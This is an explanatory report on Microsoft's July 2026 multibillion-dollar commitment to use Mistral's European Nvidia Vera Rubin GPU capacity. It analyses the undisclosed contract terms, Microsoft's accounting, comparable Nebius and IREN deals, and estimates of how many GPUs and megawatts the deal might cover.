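# Microsoft's multibillion-dollar commitment to use Mistral's European compute capacity

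## What did Microsoft and Mistral agree in July 2026?

On 21 July 2026, Microsoft committed to spending billions of dollars to use AI hardware that Mistral, a French AI company, is building in Europe. Microsoft wants the hardware for AI development and for the cloud and AI services it sells. The companies also extended an earlier agreement under which Microsoft distributes Mistral's AI models.

Microsoft and Mistral published no contract. Their press release announcing the deal (Microsoft and Mistral, 2026) has only a few sentences on the hardware. Most of what outsiders know comes from those sentences and from a joint interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Jeffrey Dastin reported the interview for Reuters the same day in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*.

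### The companies and the hardware

Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023, after working for large American technology companies. They started with about fifteen people, mostly researchers, and released their first language model openly, so that anyone could modify it and run it anywhere. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) is the transcript of a French parliamentary hearing on 12 May 2026, where Mensch described the company under oath. By then Mistral had 1,000 staff, a valuation of €12 billion and a target of €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. Its customers included BNP Paribas, Stellantis and several French public bodies, and about three quarters of its sales came from Europe. By September, after a new funding round, its valuation had passed €21 billion, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité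 de calcul européenne* (2026).

Mistral has two lines of business. It sells software, often tailored to one client, that companies use to hand tasks over to AI. It also runs models for customers and charges by the amount of text or other data that goes in and comes out. Running the models takes a great many GPUs.

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. GPUs perform most of the computation in both training (building a model from data) and inference (running the finished model for users). Operators mount them in racks inside data centres, buildings that supply power, cooling and network connections. The Microsoft deal uses Vera Rubin, the 2026 generation of hardware from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia sells it mainly as the NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that works as a single machine.

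The industry usually measures a data centre by its electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Chips change every year or two, but a site's power supply sets a lasting limit on how many it can run. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral thinks in megawatts when it finances its projects. He said that one GPU draws about 2 kilowatts, which works out to roughly 500 GPUs per megawatt, and that Mistral needed tens of megawatts just to train its own models. The company aims for 200 MW by 2027 and 1 GW by 2030. AFP's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* notes that 1 GW is roughly the output of one French nuclear reactor.

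Megawatts are also an imperfect measure, because newer chips produce more output from the same electricity. NVIDIA advertises that Vera Rubin produces up to ten times as much model output per megawatt as the previous generation. That is a vendor's best case, although CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, measured a gain of that size with one model, DeepSeek-R1.

Few AI users build this infrastructure themselves. Mensch estimated that 1 GW of capacity costs $50 billion over five years. Customers can instead rent GPUs from a supplier that buys, houses and runs them. Mensch put the rent for half a GPU at roughly €10,000 a year. Some customers rent whole machines and install their own software ("bare metal"), while others also pay the supplier to manage the software.

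Microsoft rents out computing through Azure, one of the world's major cloud services. Under the July agreement, it also pays Mistral for computing capacity. A company that buys an AI service from Azure may in future be using machines that Microsoft rents from Mistral.

### What the release contains

According to the summary at the top of the release, Microsoft will use Mistral's growing stock of GPUs in Europe for two things: AI development, and running the cloud and AI products that Microsoft sells. The companies call this "a multibillion dollar commitment from Microsoft", so Microsoft is paying Mistral. Microsoft is taking only "part of" the capacity, according to the line under the headline. Mistral has the rest for its own models and other customers, though nobody outside the two companies knows how the split works.

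"AI development" could refer to Microsoft's own engineers training models or to Azure customers building applications. Dastin reported that Azure customers will be able to develop software using Mistral's data centres in France, which does not rule out Microsoft training models as well. The difference matters because training a large model ties up a big block of closely linked GPUs for weeks or months, whereas customers' applications can run in smaller pieces and in more places.

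Further down, the companies wrote that Mistral is adding capacity with "thousands of the latest NVIDIA Vera Rubin GPUs". It is easy to read this as the number Microsoft will get. It is the number Mistral is adding, and Microsoft's part of it could be much smaller. (Nvidia, in its own post that day, wrote of "tens of thousands", but for Mistral's data centres and Microsoft's European infrastructure together.)

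The new GPUs are to provide "a shared platform for training, inference and large-scale deployment". The companies did not explain who shares it. The phrase probably means that Mistral, Microsoft and other customers will use the same stock of hardware for several kinds of work. It could mean either that Microsoft has its own reserved racks or that it draws on a common pool as needed.

Much of this hardware was probably not running when the companies made the announcement, which would mean Microsoft promised to use machines that Mistral still had to install and connect. The companies wrote that Mistral "is adding" capacity. Nvidia's post on the worldwide launch of Vera Rubin lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius as the companies that already had racks running. It lists Mistral separately, among the companies deploying the system.

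Most of the release is about software. Microsoft added Mistral's Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 models to Foundry, its service for building AI applications. It also added Medium 3.5 to Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI assistants. Customers can also run Mistral's models on their own premises through Azure Local, even without an outside connection.

### How Microsoft became the customer

In the two companies' first agreement, Microsoft supplied the computing. It announced a multi-year partnership in February 2024 under which Azure would provide Mistral with computing for training and inference, and would sell access to Mistral's commercial models. The fullest public account of the terms is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), a decision in which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that it had no jurisdiction to review the partnership. Mistral had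 committed to use Azure for a number of years, which the CMA withheld as commercially confidential. Microsoft had also put €15 million into Mistral's convertible bonds, which are loans that turn into shares when the borrower next raises money. Microsoft's bonds were part of a €120 million issue and would have converted into less than 1% of Mistral at the valuation of the time.

These ties were modest. The CMA found that even the computing capacity Microsoft supplied was a fairly small part of what Mistral had under contract across all its suppliers.

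Mistral (2025) launched Mistral Compute, its business of building AI data centres and selling access to them, on 11 June 2025. The company said it had built a platform to train its own models because GPUs were scarce and expensive and the software tools were patchy, and that it would now open that platform to others. It promised tens of thousands of GPUs, in any form from bare-metal servers to a fully managed service. NVIDIA said the first phase would have 18,000 Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Vera Rubin. BNP Paribas, Orange, SNCF and Thales were among the launch partners.

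The deal with Microsoft is less of a departure from Mistral's 2025 plan than it looks. Mistral had promoted its independence, arguing that AI infrastructure should not belong to "two or three powerful companies" and offering an alternative to American and Chinese clouds. A little over a year later, its best-known customer was one of the largest American cloud providers. But in the launch text, Mistral had also invited American and Chinese companies that wanted to serve customers in Europe with AI running in the region, and Microsoft fit that description in 2026.

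AFP reported that Mistral was one of several AI developers that had begun selling computing capacity to larger companies or rivals as chips grew scarce. It cited a May deal between Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Anthropic as another example.

Azure still distributes Mistral's models, and Mensch said that two thirds of Mistral's customers already work with Microsoft. The CMA withheld the length of the 2024 commitment, so Mistral may still be buying computing from Azure while it sells its own to Microsoft.

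### Invest, fund, spend or rent?

Reporters used at least four different verbs to describe what Microsoft is doing, each implying something different about who owns the hardware and who pays for it first.

"Invest" is the most misleading word used for the deal. *Microsoft invests billions in European AI expansion of Mistral* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) uses it in its title, and the trade publication The Stack wrote that Microsoft will "invest billions". An investor normally gets an asset, such as shares, a claim to repayment or the equipment itself. Smith told Reuters that the deal included no new financial stake in Mistral, and the TechCentral.ie article also reports this. Microsoft's €15 million investment in 2024 was separate, and was less than a hundredth of $2 billion, which is about the smallest amount that could be called multibillion.

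"Fund" was more common. Reuters used it in its headline. Tolomia (2026) wrote in *Microsoft is deepening its Mistral partnership with a multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal* that Microsoft was pledging billions "to fund Mistral's data center growth", and Stanciuc (2026) used the stronger word "bankroll" in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Funding a data centre means providing the money to build it, before it has earned anything, whereas a customer usually pays later, once it can be used. The release mentions no loan, grant or advance payment. Microsoft may have agreed to pay some of the money up front, but neither company has disclosed this.

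Microsoft could fairly be said to fund Mistral Compute indirectly. Mistral told AFP that the deal "gives us greater visibility to speed up the financing" of it. A company that can show lenders a large future income from Microsoft should find it easier to borrow. The lenders would then pay for construction, and Microsoft's payments would help repay them.

Below the headline, Dastin wrote that Microsoft had agreed to "spend billions of dollars on" Mistral's infrastructure, which is accurate but doesn't specify what Microsoft gets for the money. AFP's word, "rent", is closest to the release, in which Microsoft pays to use some of the GPUs that the companies consistently describe as Mistral's. The companies did not use the word "rent" for the agreement themselves, and the trade site BTW Media noted that they had not said who owns each system. Microsoft could in principle own some of the machines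 and pay Mistral to house them, but nothing in the release suggests this. "Rent" is the best short description as long as the contract stays private.

Mistral did not settle the matter in August, when it referred only to "an expanded partnership with Microsoft to increase compute capacity in Europe" (Mistral, 2026).

### What the companies did not disclose

Microsoft declined to give a dollar figure for its commitment, and Mensch declined to give Reuters any specifics. Nearly all the information needed to work out what the deal is worth to either company is missing.

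| | What the companies disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "Multibillion-dollar" | The exact sum, the currency and the payment schedule |
| Term | Nothing | The number of years, and any right to extend or leave |
| GPUs | Mistral is adding "thousands" of Vera Rubin GPUs | The exact number, and Microsoft's share |
| Power | Nothing for this deal; Mistral's target for the whole company is 1 GW by 2030 | The megawatts set aside for Microsoft |
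| Sites | Europe in the release; France in the Reuters report | Which data centres |
| Start | Nothing | When Microsoft's use begins, and how fast it grows |

BTW Media also noted that the companies have not said who bears the cost if the GPUs stand idle. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. Under a looser arrangement, Microsoft could use less when demand was weak, leaving Mistral with expensive idle machines and no income from them. The word "commitment" suggests a take-or-pay contract, but the companies have not confirmed this.

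## What are the value and length of the commitment?

The companies have published neither. They say only that the commitment is "multibillion dollar", and Mensch declined to give Dastin any specifics.

No exact figure seems to have come out since. In France, Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft et Mistral renforcent leur partenariat dans l'IA* put the deal at "plusieurs Md$" (several billion dollars), the press release's wording in French. Mistral mentioned the partnership again in August without giving a number. On 28 October, Microsoft reported results for the quarter to September, the first to end after the announcement. The headline results in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* cover revenue, profit and growth by business line, but not what Microsoft owes any one supplier.

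"Multibillion" implies at least $2 billion but has no obvious upper limit. For example, Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out GPUs, announced a "multi-billion dollar agreement" with Microsoft in a September 2025 press release. Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2025), a regulatory filing made the same day, put the value at about $17.4 billion.

Nebius is listed on Nasdaq, so it reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the contract was important news for a company of its size. Mistral has no public shareholders to inform. Microsoft has them, but it has little reason to describe such a contract separately, because even a $5 billion contract would be less than 1% of the $743.8 billion in contractual obligations it had at the end of June 2026.

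### What Microsoft may have promised

The commitment's total value is hard to interpret without knowing its length. For example, if Microsoft paid $5 billion over five years, Mistral would receive an average of $1 billion a year. Over ten years, it would average $500 million a year, and much of the money would arrive after the original GPUs had become outdated.

The same headline number can also describe different promises, depending on the type of contract. Microsoft may have reserved capacity, in which case Mistral would set aside a fixed number of GPUs and Microsoft would pay an agreed price to have them available. The value of the contract would be the number of GPUs times the price times the length of the term, but the amount Mistral earned would depend on delivery. If half the GPUs came online a year late, Microsoft would normally not pay for them during that year, and Mistral would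 never earn that money unless the end date moved too.

A reservation can also include a take-or-pay clause, which may cover only part of the capacity. Suppose a contract is worth $5 billion at full use and Microsoft must pay for at least 80% of the capacity, even if it uses less. Mistral can then count on $4 billion if it delivers, and the other $1 billion depends on Microsoft's demand. The word "multibillion" could describe either the guaranteed $4 billion or the full $5 billion.

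Under a minimum-spend agreement, Microsoft would promise to spend a certain sum with Mistral by a certain date, without tying the money to particular machines. It could spend slowly at first and catch up later, and it might also be free to spend part of the money on other Mistral services. If GPU rents fell by a third, a customer with a minimum spend at market prices would get 50% more computing for the same money, while a customer with a fixed-price reservation would keep paying the old rate.

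The deal could also be a lease, which gives a customer control over particular equipment or space for a set period. A customer might lease an empty hall with power and cooling and install its own GPUs, or lease the GPUs too. Since the chips make up most of the cost, $3 billion would rent a much bigger site without them. The Mistral deal probably includes the GPUs, because Microsoft and Mistral wrote that Microsoft would use Mistral's GPU infrastructure.

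Finally, a headline sum may include purchases that the customer has not yet decided to make. Nebius's $17.4 billion figure excludes additional services or capacity that Microsoft can choose to buy, which would bring the total to about $19.4 billion. Microsoft and Mistral gave no such breakdown, so some of their "multibillion" sum could be optional, although the word "commitment" suggests otherwise.

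BTW Media argued that an exact value and term would show which kind of contract this is. Those figures would help, but "$5 billion over five years" could describe any of the contracts above. It would be more informative to know what Microsoft owes if it uses less capacity than planned, and what it owes if Mistral is late.

### Why the deal cannot be found in Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft reports its future obligations in its annual report, and the one for the year to 30 June 2026 has two places where a contract like the one with Mistral could appear.

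One line, purchase commitments, stood at $194.1 billion. According to a footnote, these relate mainly to data centres and include open purchase orders and take-or-pay contracts. Of the total, $169.0 billion falls due by June 2027 and $25.1 billion after that.

Microsoft also reports leases. Once a lease begins, Microsoft records what it owes as a liability on its balance sheet, and these liabilities came to $88.5 billion. A lease that Microsoft has signed but that hasn't begun, perhaps because the building isn't finished, appears only in a note, not on the balance sheet. Those leases came to $329.1 billion, "primarily for datacenters". They start between fiscal years 2027 and 2033 and last one to 20 years.

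(The report's table of contractual obligations shows $443.5 billion for leases. That is almost exactly the payments due on leases already running, $114.4 billion, plus the $329.1 billion. Anyone who adds the $329.1 billion to the table's total is therefore counting it twice.)

The accounts in Microsoft's annual report stop on 30 June, and the companies announced the deal on 21 July without saying when they signed it. If they signed in July, the report's figures don't include the commitment. The table of obligations and the note on leases don't name Mistral, but they don't name other suppliers of computing capacity either.

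It's also unclear which of the two totals would include the contract. Under US accounting rules, a contract counts as a lease if it gives the customer control of identified equipment for a period of time. That could apply to racks that Mistral reserves for Microsoft alone. A lease is less likely if Microsoft draws on a common pool, in which case a take-or-pay contract would belong with the purchase commitments. Microsoft's leases already include servers and network equipment as well as buildings, so the contract could be a lease even though Mistral is supplying machines. In the July release, Microsoft described its infrastructure as a combination of its own data centres, "leased facilities" and collaborations with third-party providers. The Mistral deal sounds most like a collaboration with a provider, but the release is weak evidence of how accountants will treat the contract.

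Even when a contract's price is known, it is hard to tell whether Microsoft counts it as a purchase commitment or a lease. Microsoft's agreements with Nebius and with IREN, another company that rents out GPUs, are together worth $27.1 billion. If both are on schedule and Microsoft pays evenly over five years, roughly $20 billion of that would be due after June 2027. If both were purchase commitments, they would make up about four fifths of Microsoft's total purchase commitments after that date. Microsoft doesn't disclose in its annual report how it classifies the two contracts. Both could be purchase commitments, but it seems at least as likely that Microsoft treats one or both as leases.

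Microsoft's leases that had not begun were worth $92.7 billion in June 2025, so the total more than tripled in a year. The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) reported the latest jump. A $5 billion contract would be less than 4% of that $130 billion, and a reader could not tell it apart from a somewhat larger data centre elsewhere. Other large technology companies have similar totals. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, counted about $1.3 trillion across Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle.

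Microsoft may not spend all of the $329.1 billion. Some of the leases depend on contractual conditions, as BTW Media pointed out in a separate article, and Microsoft doesn't report what share of the leases that is.

Capital spending is no better a guide. Microsoft recently began spreading the cost of its buildings over more years, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that more of its future data centre leases would therefore count as operating leases instead of finance leases. An operating lease is treated more like rent, and a finance lease more like a purchase on credit. CFO Dive reported that this accounting change lowered Microsoft's expected capital spending for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion, a difference that is probably larger than the whole Mistral deal.

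### The contracts with Nebius and IREN

Microsoft's contracts with other GPU suppliers are a better guide, because two of the suppliers, Nebius and IREN, report to the SEC and had to tell their investors about theirs. Nebius announced its contract on 8 September 2025, and IREN (2025) announced its own on 3 November.

| | Nebius | IREN |
|---|---|---|
| Value | About $17.4 billion; about $19.4 billion if Microsoft buys more | About $9.7 billion |
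| Length | Five years | Five years |
| Prepayment | None mentioned | 20%, or about $1.9 billion |
| What Microsoft gets | Dedicated GPU capacity at a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey | Access to Nvidia GB300 GPUs in Childress, Texas |
| Delivery | In stages during 2025 and 2026, with damages for lateness | In phases through 2026, as new liquid-cooled data centres open |
| Condition for starting | Nebius must first confirm that it has the financing it needs | None among the headline terms |
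| Termination | Microsoft can cancel a late stage; either side can leave after a serious breach or insolvency | Not among the headline terms |

According to the Nebius filing, Microsoft pays the full $17.4 billion if Nebius deploys all the GPUs and keeps them available. If Nebius misses a delivery date, it gets a grace period and may offer capacity elsewhere. If it can't provide that capacity, Microsoft can cancel that stage of the contract without ending the rest. A supplier that missed one stage might therefore keep the contract but earn much less than the announced total.

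Either party can terminate if the other commits a material breach and does not fix it within 60 days. Either can also terminate if the other becomes insolvent, unless that company is reorganising under Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a business keep operating while it deals with its debts.

The financing condition is perhaps the most relevant one to Mistral. Neither Nebius nor Microsoft had any obligations under their contract until Nebius confirmed that it had raised any additional money it needed for the equipment. Nebius could therefore announce a $17.4 billion contract and use it to find lenders before it was bound to deliver. If Microsoft gave Mistral similar terms, the commitment announced in July may not have been fully in force that day. Mistral's remark to AFP about speeding up its financing suggests that at least some of the money was still to come, but neither Microsoft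 nor Mistral has mentioned such a condition.

Microsoft's contracts with IREN and Nebius differ on prepayment. IREN gets a fifth of the contract value in advance, equal to a full year's payments and about a third of the $5.8 billion it agreed to pay Dell for the GPUs and related equipment. Nebius mentioned no prepayment, and planned to pay for its equipment with income from the contract and debt secured on the contract. Microsoft has evidently been willing to pay in advance at least once, but these two contracts don't show whether it did so for Mistral.

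### A likely term and a rough value

The best guess for the length of the Mistral deal is five years. Microsoft chose that term for both GPU rental contracts in the table, and Mensch used the same period when he estimated the cost of 1 GW of capacity. Mistral's European Compute Units, which give customers future compute access in return for multi-year spending commitments, also have a five-year term.

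There is also an economic reason for it. A seller needs several years of income to recover the price of the chips, while a buyer doesn't want to keep paying for them long after better ones arrive. Buildings keep their value longer. Microsoft's finance leases have an average of 13 years left, which would be unusually long for a contract mainly about GPUs.

Still, this is an inference from a small number of cases, and Microsoft may have had reasons to choose a different length in Europe. If it sees Mistral's capacity as a stopgap until its own data centres are ready, it might want only two or three years. If Mistral's lenders insisted on a longer period of guaranteed income, the commitment could last more than five years.

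The value is harder to estimate. Microsoft's $9.7 billion contract with IREN uses data centres that will support 200 MW of computing equipment. Mistral is aiming for the same capacity across the whole company by 2027. Mensch's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt over five years gives a similar figure, $10 billion for 200 MW. Microsoft is taking only part of Mistral's capacity, so a five-year contract limited to what Mistral plans to have by 2027 would probably be worth less than $10 billion. That leaves a range of roughly $2 billion to $10 billion.

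This estimate could be too high or too low. The contract may extend to capacity that Mistral builds after 2027 on its way to 1 GW, in which case it could be worth more than $10 billion. Mensch was also describing a cost, and Mistral will want to charge more than its costs.

The comparison with IREN is also imperfect. IREN's GB300s belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, while Mistral is installing Vera Rubin, so the hardware price per megawatt will differ. Electricity, construction and labour cost different amounts in Texas and France. GPUs had also become scarcer by July 2026, which should have allowed Mistral to ask for a higher price or a longer commitment than IREN could eight months earlier.

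Mistral also differs from Nebius and IREN, which signed contracts to supply computing. Mistral needs GPUs for its own models, and it negotiated with Microsoft over distributing those models at the same time as the compute deal. It might have accepted a lower rent in return for better access to Microsoft's customers, or Microsoft might have paid extra for a European partner. The price therefore may not match the market rate for GPUs.

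The comparisons are also biased toward large contracts. Nebius and IREN disclosed theirs because the sums were large enough to matter to shareholders. Microsoft may have smaller agreements with private companies that never published the terms, and the Mistral deal could resemble those more closely, which is a reason to take the lower part of the range seriously.

Even $2 billion would be a lot of money for Mistral. Spread over five years, it would bring in $400 million a year, about a third of the €1 billion in revenue the company was aiming for in 2026. At $10 billion over the same period, Microsoft would pay Mistral $2 billion a year, well above that target.

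## How much computing capacity could Microsoft be getting?

The companies haven't disclosed the capacity. Based on GPU rental prices, Microsoft is probably getting between 6,000 and 23,000 GPUs, or about 80 to 320 racks, but the true number could be twice as high.

### "Thousands" or "tens of thousands"?

Neither published GPU count is Microsoft's share. The "thousands" in Microsoft and Mistral's release refers to all the GPUs Mistral is adding, and the "tens of thousands" in NVIDIA's post also includes Microsoft's European infrastructure.

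The larger number therefore probably includes machines unrelated to Mistral. Microsoft has other suppliers in Europe, including Nscale, a London company that plans to provide it with more than 66,000 of the same GPUs in Portugal. That order alone would account for "tens of thousands". The chipmaker didn't list the sites it was counting.

### The Vera Rubin rack

Each NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that send work to the GPUs. Each GPU has 288 GB of fast memory, so the GPUs in a rack have about 20.7 TB in total. Fast links between the GPUs let operators spread a model that is too big for one GPU across the whole rack. A rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes, according to ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), and costs up to $8.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*.

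NVIDIA rates the rack at 227 kW at its highest power setting, or about 3.2 kW per GPU including the rack's other equipment. This is a planning figure, and actual use is often lower. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, gives a range of roughly 190 to more than 230 kW.

Air can't carry away that much heat, so the racks need liquid cooling that runs directly to the chips. The liquid can enter the rack at 45°C, so in a cool climate outside air can bring it back down to that temperature for most of the year, without chillers that use a lot of power. NVIDIA gives the example of Ireland, where a data centre might need extra cooling only in the hottest weeks, whereas one in Arizona might need it for much of the year. A site that uses less power for cooling can run more GPUs.

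Estimates of how many GPUs fit in a megawatt vary a lot:

- NVIDIA puts 40,000 in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW each. This assumes a site designed for 45°C cooling and software that moves unused power between racks, which together make room for up to 40% more GPUs. Without that gain, the figure would be about 3.5 kW.
- Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's design for complete data centres, allows 5 MW for 1,152 GPUs, or about 4.3 kW each.

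Mensch's figure of 2 kW per GPU looks too low for this hardware, since a Rubin chip alone can draw 2.3 kW. He may have been thinking of an earlier generation. The lower of the two estimates above suits inference better than training, because training tends to keep every GPU near full power and leaves little spare power to share.

### Is it really ten times more efficient?

Nvidia's claim of up to ten times more output per megawatt is relative to the GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell rack. Output is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. On its product page, Nvidia bases the claim on the Kimi-K2 Thinking model, with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens.

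CoreWeave got its tenfold result with a different model, DeepSeek-R1, running it on both racks at the same response speed. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, went through the results for the research firm SemiAnalysis and found several reasons not to apply the number generally:

- The gain reaches ten only at around 150 tokens per second for each user, which is about 50% faster than the "fast mode" of today's leading models. At low speeds it is less than threefold.
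- CoreWeave compared Vera Rubin with the GB200 as it performed in 2025. Better software has made the older rack much faster since then.
- The test used a pre-production rack, with no network connecting it to other racks, and short single exchanges instead of the long tasks that AI agents perform.

The last point may understate Vera Rubin's advantage, because its larger and faster memory should help most with long tasks and very large models. The choice of baseline matters more for someone deciding what to rent now. Ibarra and colleagues compared Vera Rubin with the GB300, a newer Blackwell rack, which was running July 2026 software. They found that Vera Rubin produced about twice as much per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and about four times as much at 200.

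NVIDIA has since made a bigger claim. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, from August, reports up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis designed the test but had not yet reviewed it.

A cautious assumption for Microsoft is that Vera Rubin does twice as much work per megawatt as the GB300. On that basis, 50 MW of Vera Rubin would do the work of about 100 MW of GB300s, and more for customers who need very fast answers.

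### Have the racks arrived?

Vera Rubin was shipping in large numbers by late 2026, though apparently no one has published evidence of a working rack at Mistral.

CoreWeave got the first Vera Rubin system running in early June. By late July, the hardware had reached Europe, where Nebius had received its first system at a site in Finland. In August, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted photographs of racks arriving at one of the company's own data centres. CoreWeave was offering Vera Rubin to its cloud customers by 1 October, as Patrizio (2026) reported in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*.

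On 17 November Nvidia announced that the NVL72 "has shipped" and was off to an "explosive start". The new generation brought in $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). At $8.8 million a rack, that is about 2,300 racks, or 160,000 GPUs. This is a crude estimate because Nvidia sells much of the rack as parts to server makers and the price is a maximum. Still, one quarter's sales were probably several times larger than anything Mistral could be setting aside for Microsoft.

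That doesn't mean Mistral has its racks. In November, 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*, a brief from a Chinese technology site, listed the same five companies with working racks that Nvidia had named in July. The list may be out of date, so Mistral's absence from it is weak evidence either way.

### From dollars to GPUs

If Microsoft is paying a set price for each GPU for every hour of the contract, the number of GPUs follows from the value, the price and the term:

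GPUs = value ÷ (hourly price × 8,760 × years)

At $4 an hour, renting one GPU around the clock for five years costs $175,200, so $2 billion would rent about 11,400 GPUs for that period and $3 billion about 17,100.

But $4 is probably too low. Ibarra and colleagues put the cost of owning and running a Rubin GPU at $3.57 an hour, which would leave the supplier only 43 cents. A better starting point is $4.92, from another SemiAnalysis study, *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026). That is what a GPU rental company would have to charge on a five-year contract, with 15% paid in advance, to earn the 15.6% annual return it typically earns on GB300s. The figure is a modelled minimum from May 2026, and no one is known to have paid it.

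Customers might pay much more. At $8 an hour, the supplier would earn 38% a year, and Vera Rubin would still be cheaper than a GB300 for the same amount of calculation. Nishball and colleagues put the maximum price at $12.25 an hour, above which a customer training models would do better to rent the older GPUs.

Rents have also been rising. In *美股業績丨輝達臨時CEO:Vera Rubin實現爆發式開局*, its report on Nvidia's November earnings call, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said B300 prices had risen more than 60% since launch. Customers were renewing contracts for even older Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price.

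However, Microsoft is a large customer with excellent credit, so Mistral might accept a lower return, particularly if the contract helps Mistral borrow. A price between $4.92 and $8 seems reasonable, but it could be lower.

The table shows how much computing capacity different combinations of inputs would buy. The figures are illustrative because the companies have disclosed none of these inputs. In the power column, the lower figure is based on 2.5 kW per GPU and the higher one on 4.3 kW.

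| Value | Price per GPU-hour | Term | GPUs | Racks | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $4.00 | 5 years | 11,400 | 159 | 29–50 MW |
| $3 billion | $4.00 | 5 years | 17,100 | 238 | 43–74 MW |
| $2 billion | $4.92 | 5 years | 9,300 | 129 | 23–40 MW |
| $5 billion | $4.92 | 5 years | 23,200 | 322 | 58–101 MW |
| $10 billion | $4.92 | 5 years | 46,400 | 645 | 116–201 MW |
| $2 billion | $8.00 | 5 years | 5,700 | 79 | 14–25 MW |
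| $5 billion | $8.00 | 5 years | 14,300 | 198 | 36–62 MW |
| $10 billion | $8.00 | 5 years | 28,500 | 396 | 71–124 MW |
| $5 billion | $4.92 | 3 years | 38,700 | 537 | 97–168 MW |
| $5 billion | $4.92 | 10 years | 11,600 | 161 | 29–50 MW |

The contract's value is the biggest unknown, because it could vary by a factor of five. The contract's length matters nearly as much, because at the same hourly price, $5 billion rents more than three times as many GPUs for three years as for ten. The gap would probably be smaller than that, since suppliers usually charge more per hour for a short contract.

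The formula also assumes that every GPU is available from the first day. If Mistral installs them in stages and the contract ends on a fixed date, Microsoft pays for fewer hours per GPU, so the same money covers more GPUs. If the average GPU arrived a year into a five-year contract, the count would be 25% higher. Extra charges for storage or technical support would lower the count.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the word "thousands". If Mistral is adding just under 10,000 GPUs, renting them all out for five years at $4.92 an hour each would bring in about $2.2 billion. Microsoft is taking only part of the capacity, but it would need about 93% of the new GPUs for its commitment to reach $2 billion, or 57% at $8 an hour.

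So either Microsoft is paying well above the minimum price, or it will use more GPUs than the release suggests. The second seems more likely. "Thousands" could loosely mean 20,000, or refer to a first batch, with the commitment also covering hardware that Mistral will install later.

### How does this compare with Mistral's plans?

At $4.92 an hour, a $2 billion commitment would use 12% to 20% of the 200 MW that Mistral wants by 2027. A $5 billion commitment would use 29% to 50%, and a $10 billion commitment would use at least 58% and possibly all of it.

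The last case is hard to believe if the commitment covers only the capacity Mistral plans to have by 2027. Mistral needs tens of megawatts for its own models, and it has other customers. If it kept 50 MW for both, the remaining 150 MW would power between 35,000 and 60,000 Rubin GPUs. A $10 billion contract could fit within that capacity, but it would make Mistral Compute mostly a supplier to Microsoft, which isn't how either company has described it.

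This is why the estimate at the start of this section stops at 23,000 GPUs, the number that $5 billion would rent at $4.92. A larger commitment is more plausible if it runs past 2027. A $10 billion commitment would use only 12% to 20% of the 1 GW that Mistral wants by 2030, although the funding and construction of that capacity are far from certain.

Microsoft has a much larger order for the same hardware elsewhere in Europe. Nscale (2026) confirmed in May that it would supply Microsoft with more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs at Sines, Portugal, starting in late 2027. It is already installing over 12,600 Blackwell Ultra GPUs for Microsoft in the first building and is investing €465 million in a second building of 200 MW. If all 66,000 Rubin GPUs go into the second building, each will have about 3 kW, which is within the range in the table.

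At $4.92 an hour, 66,000 GPUs would cost about $14 billion over five years. Mistral's share of Microsoft's European capacity looks modest, since 23,000 GPUs would be about a third of the Sines order and 6,000 would be less than a tenth. Mujtaba's *130,000 Rubin GPUs Are Being Deployed at Nscale For Microsoft* reports that Nscale is also adding 30,000 Rubin GPUs at Narvik in Norway under its deal with Microsoft. Those are also due in 2027, so Mistral's GPUs could still be useful to Microsoft if they arrive first.

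## Which data centres could hold the capacity?

Microsoft and Mistral haven't named a site. They mentioned only Europe in their release, while Dastin placed the data centres in France. This is puzzling because the only place Mistral is known to be planning to install Vera Rubin is in Sweden.

Other reports don't settle the question. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft to build out Azure infrastructure* (2026) also mentions France and cites a Microsoft announcement, but its wording is almost the same as Dastin's, so it may not be independent. Baxtel's *EcoDataCenter*, a data centre directory entry, lists Microsoft as renting capacity in both France and Sweden but gives no source.

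All of these accounts could be right. Azure customers might start on GPUs that Mistral already runs near Paris and later use Vera Rubin GPUs in Sweden. The Swedish site, at Borlänge, is the most likely location for Microsoft's Vera Rubin GPUs, but the part of it that Mistral is known to have leased is probably too small for the whole commitment.

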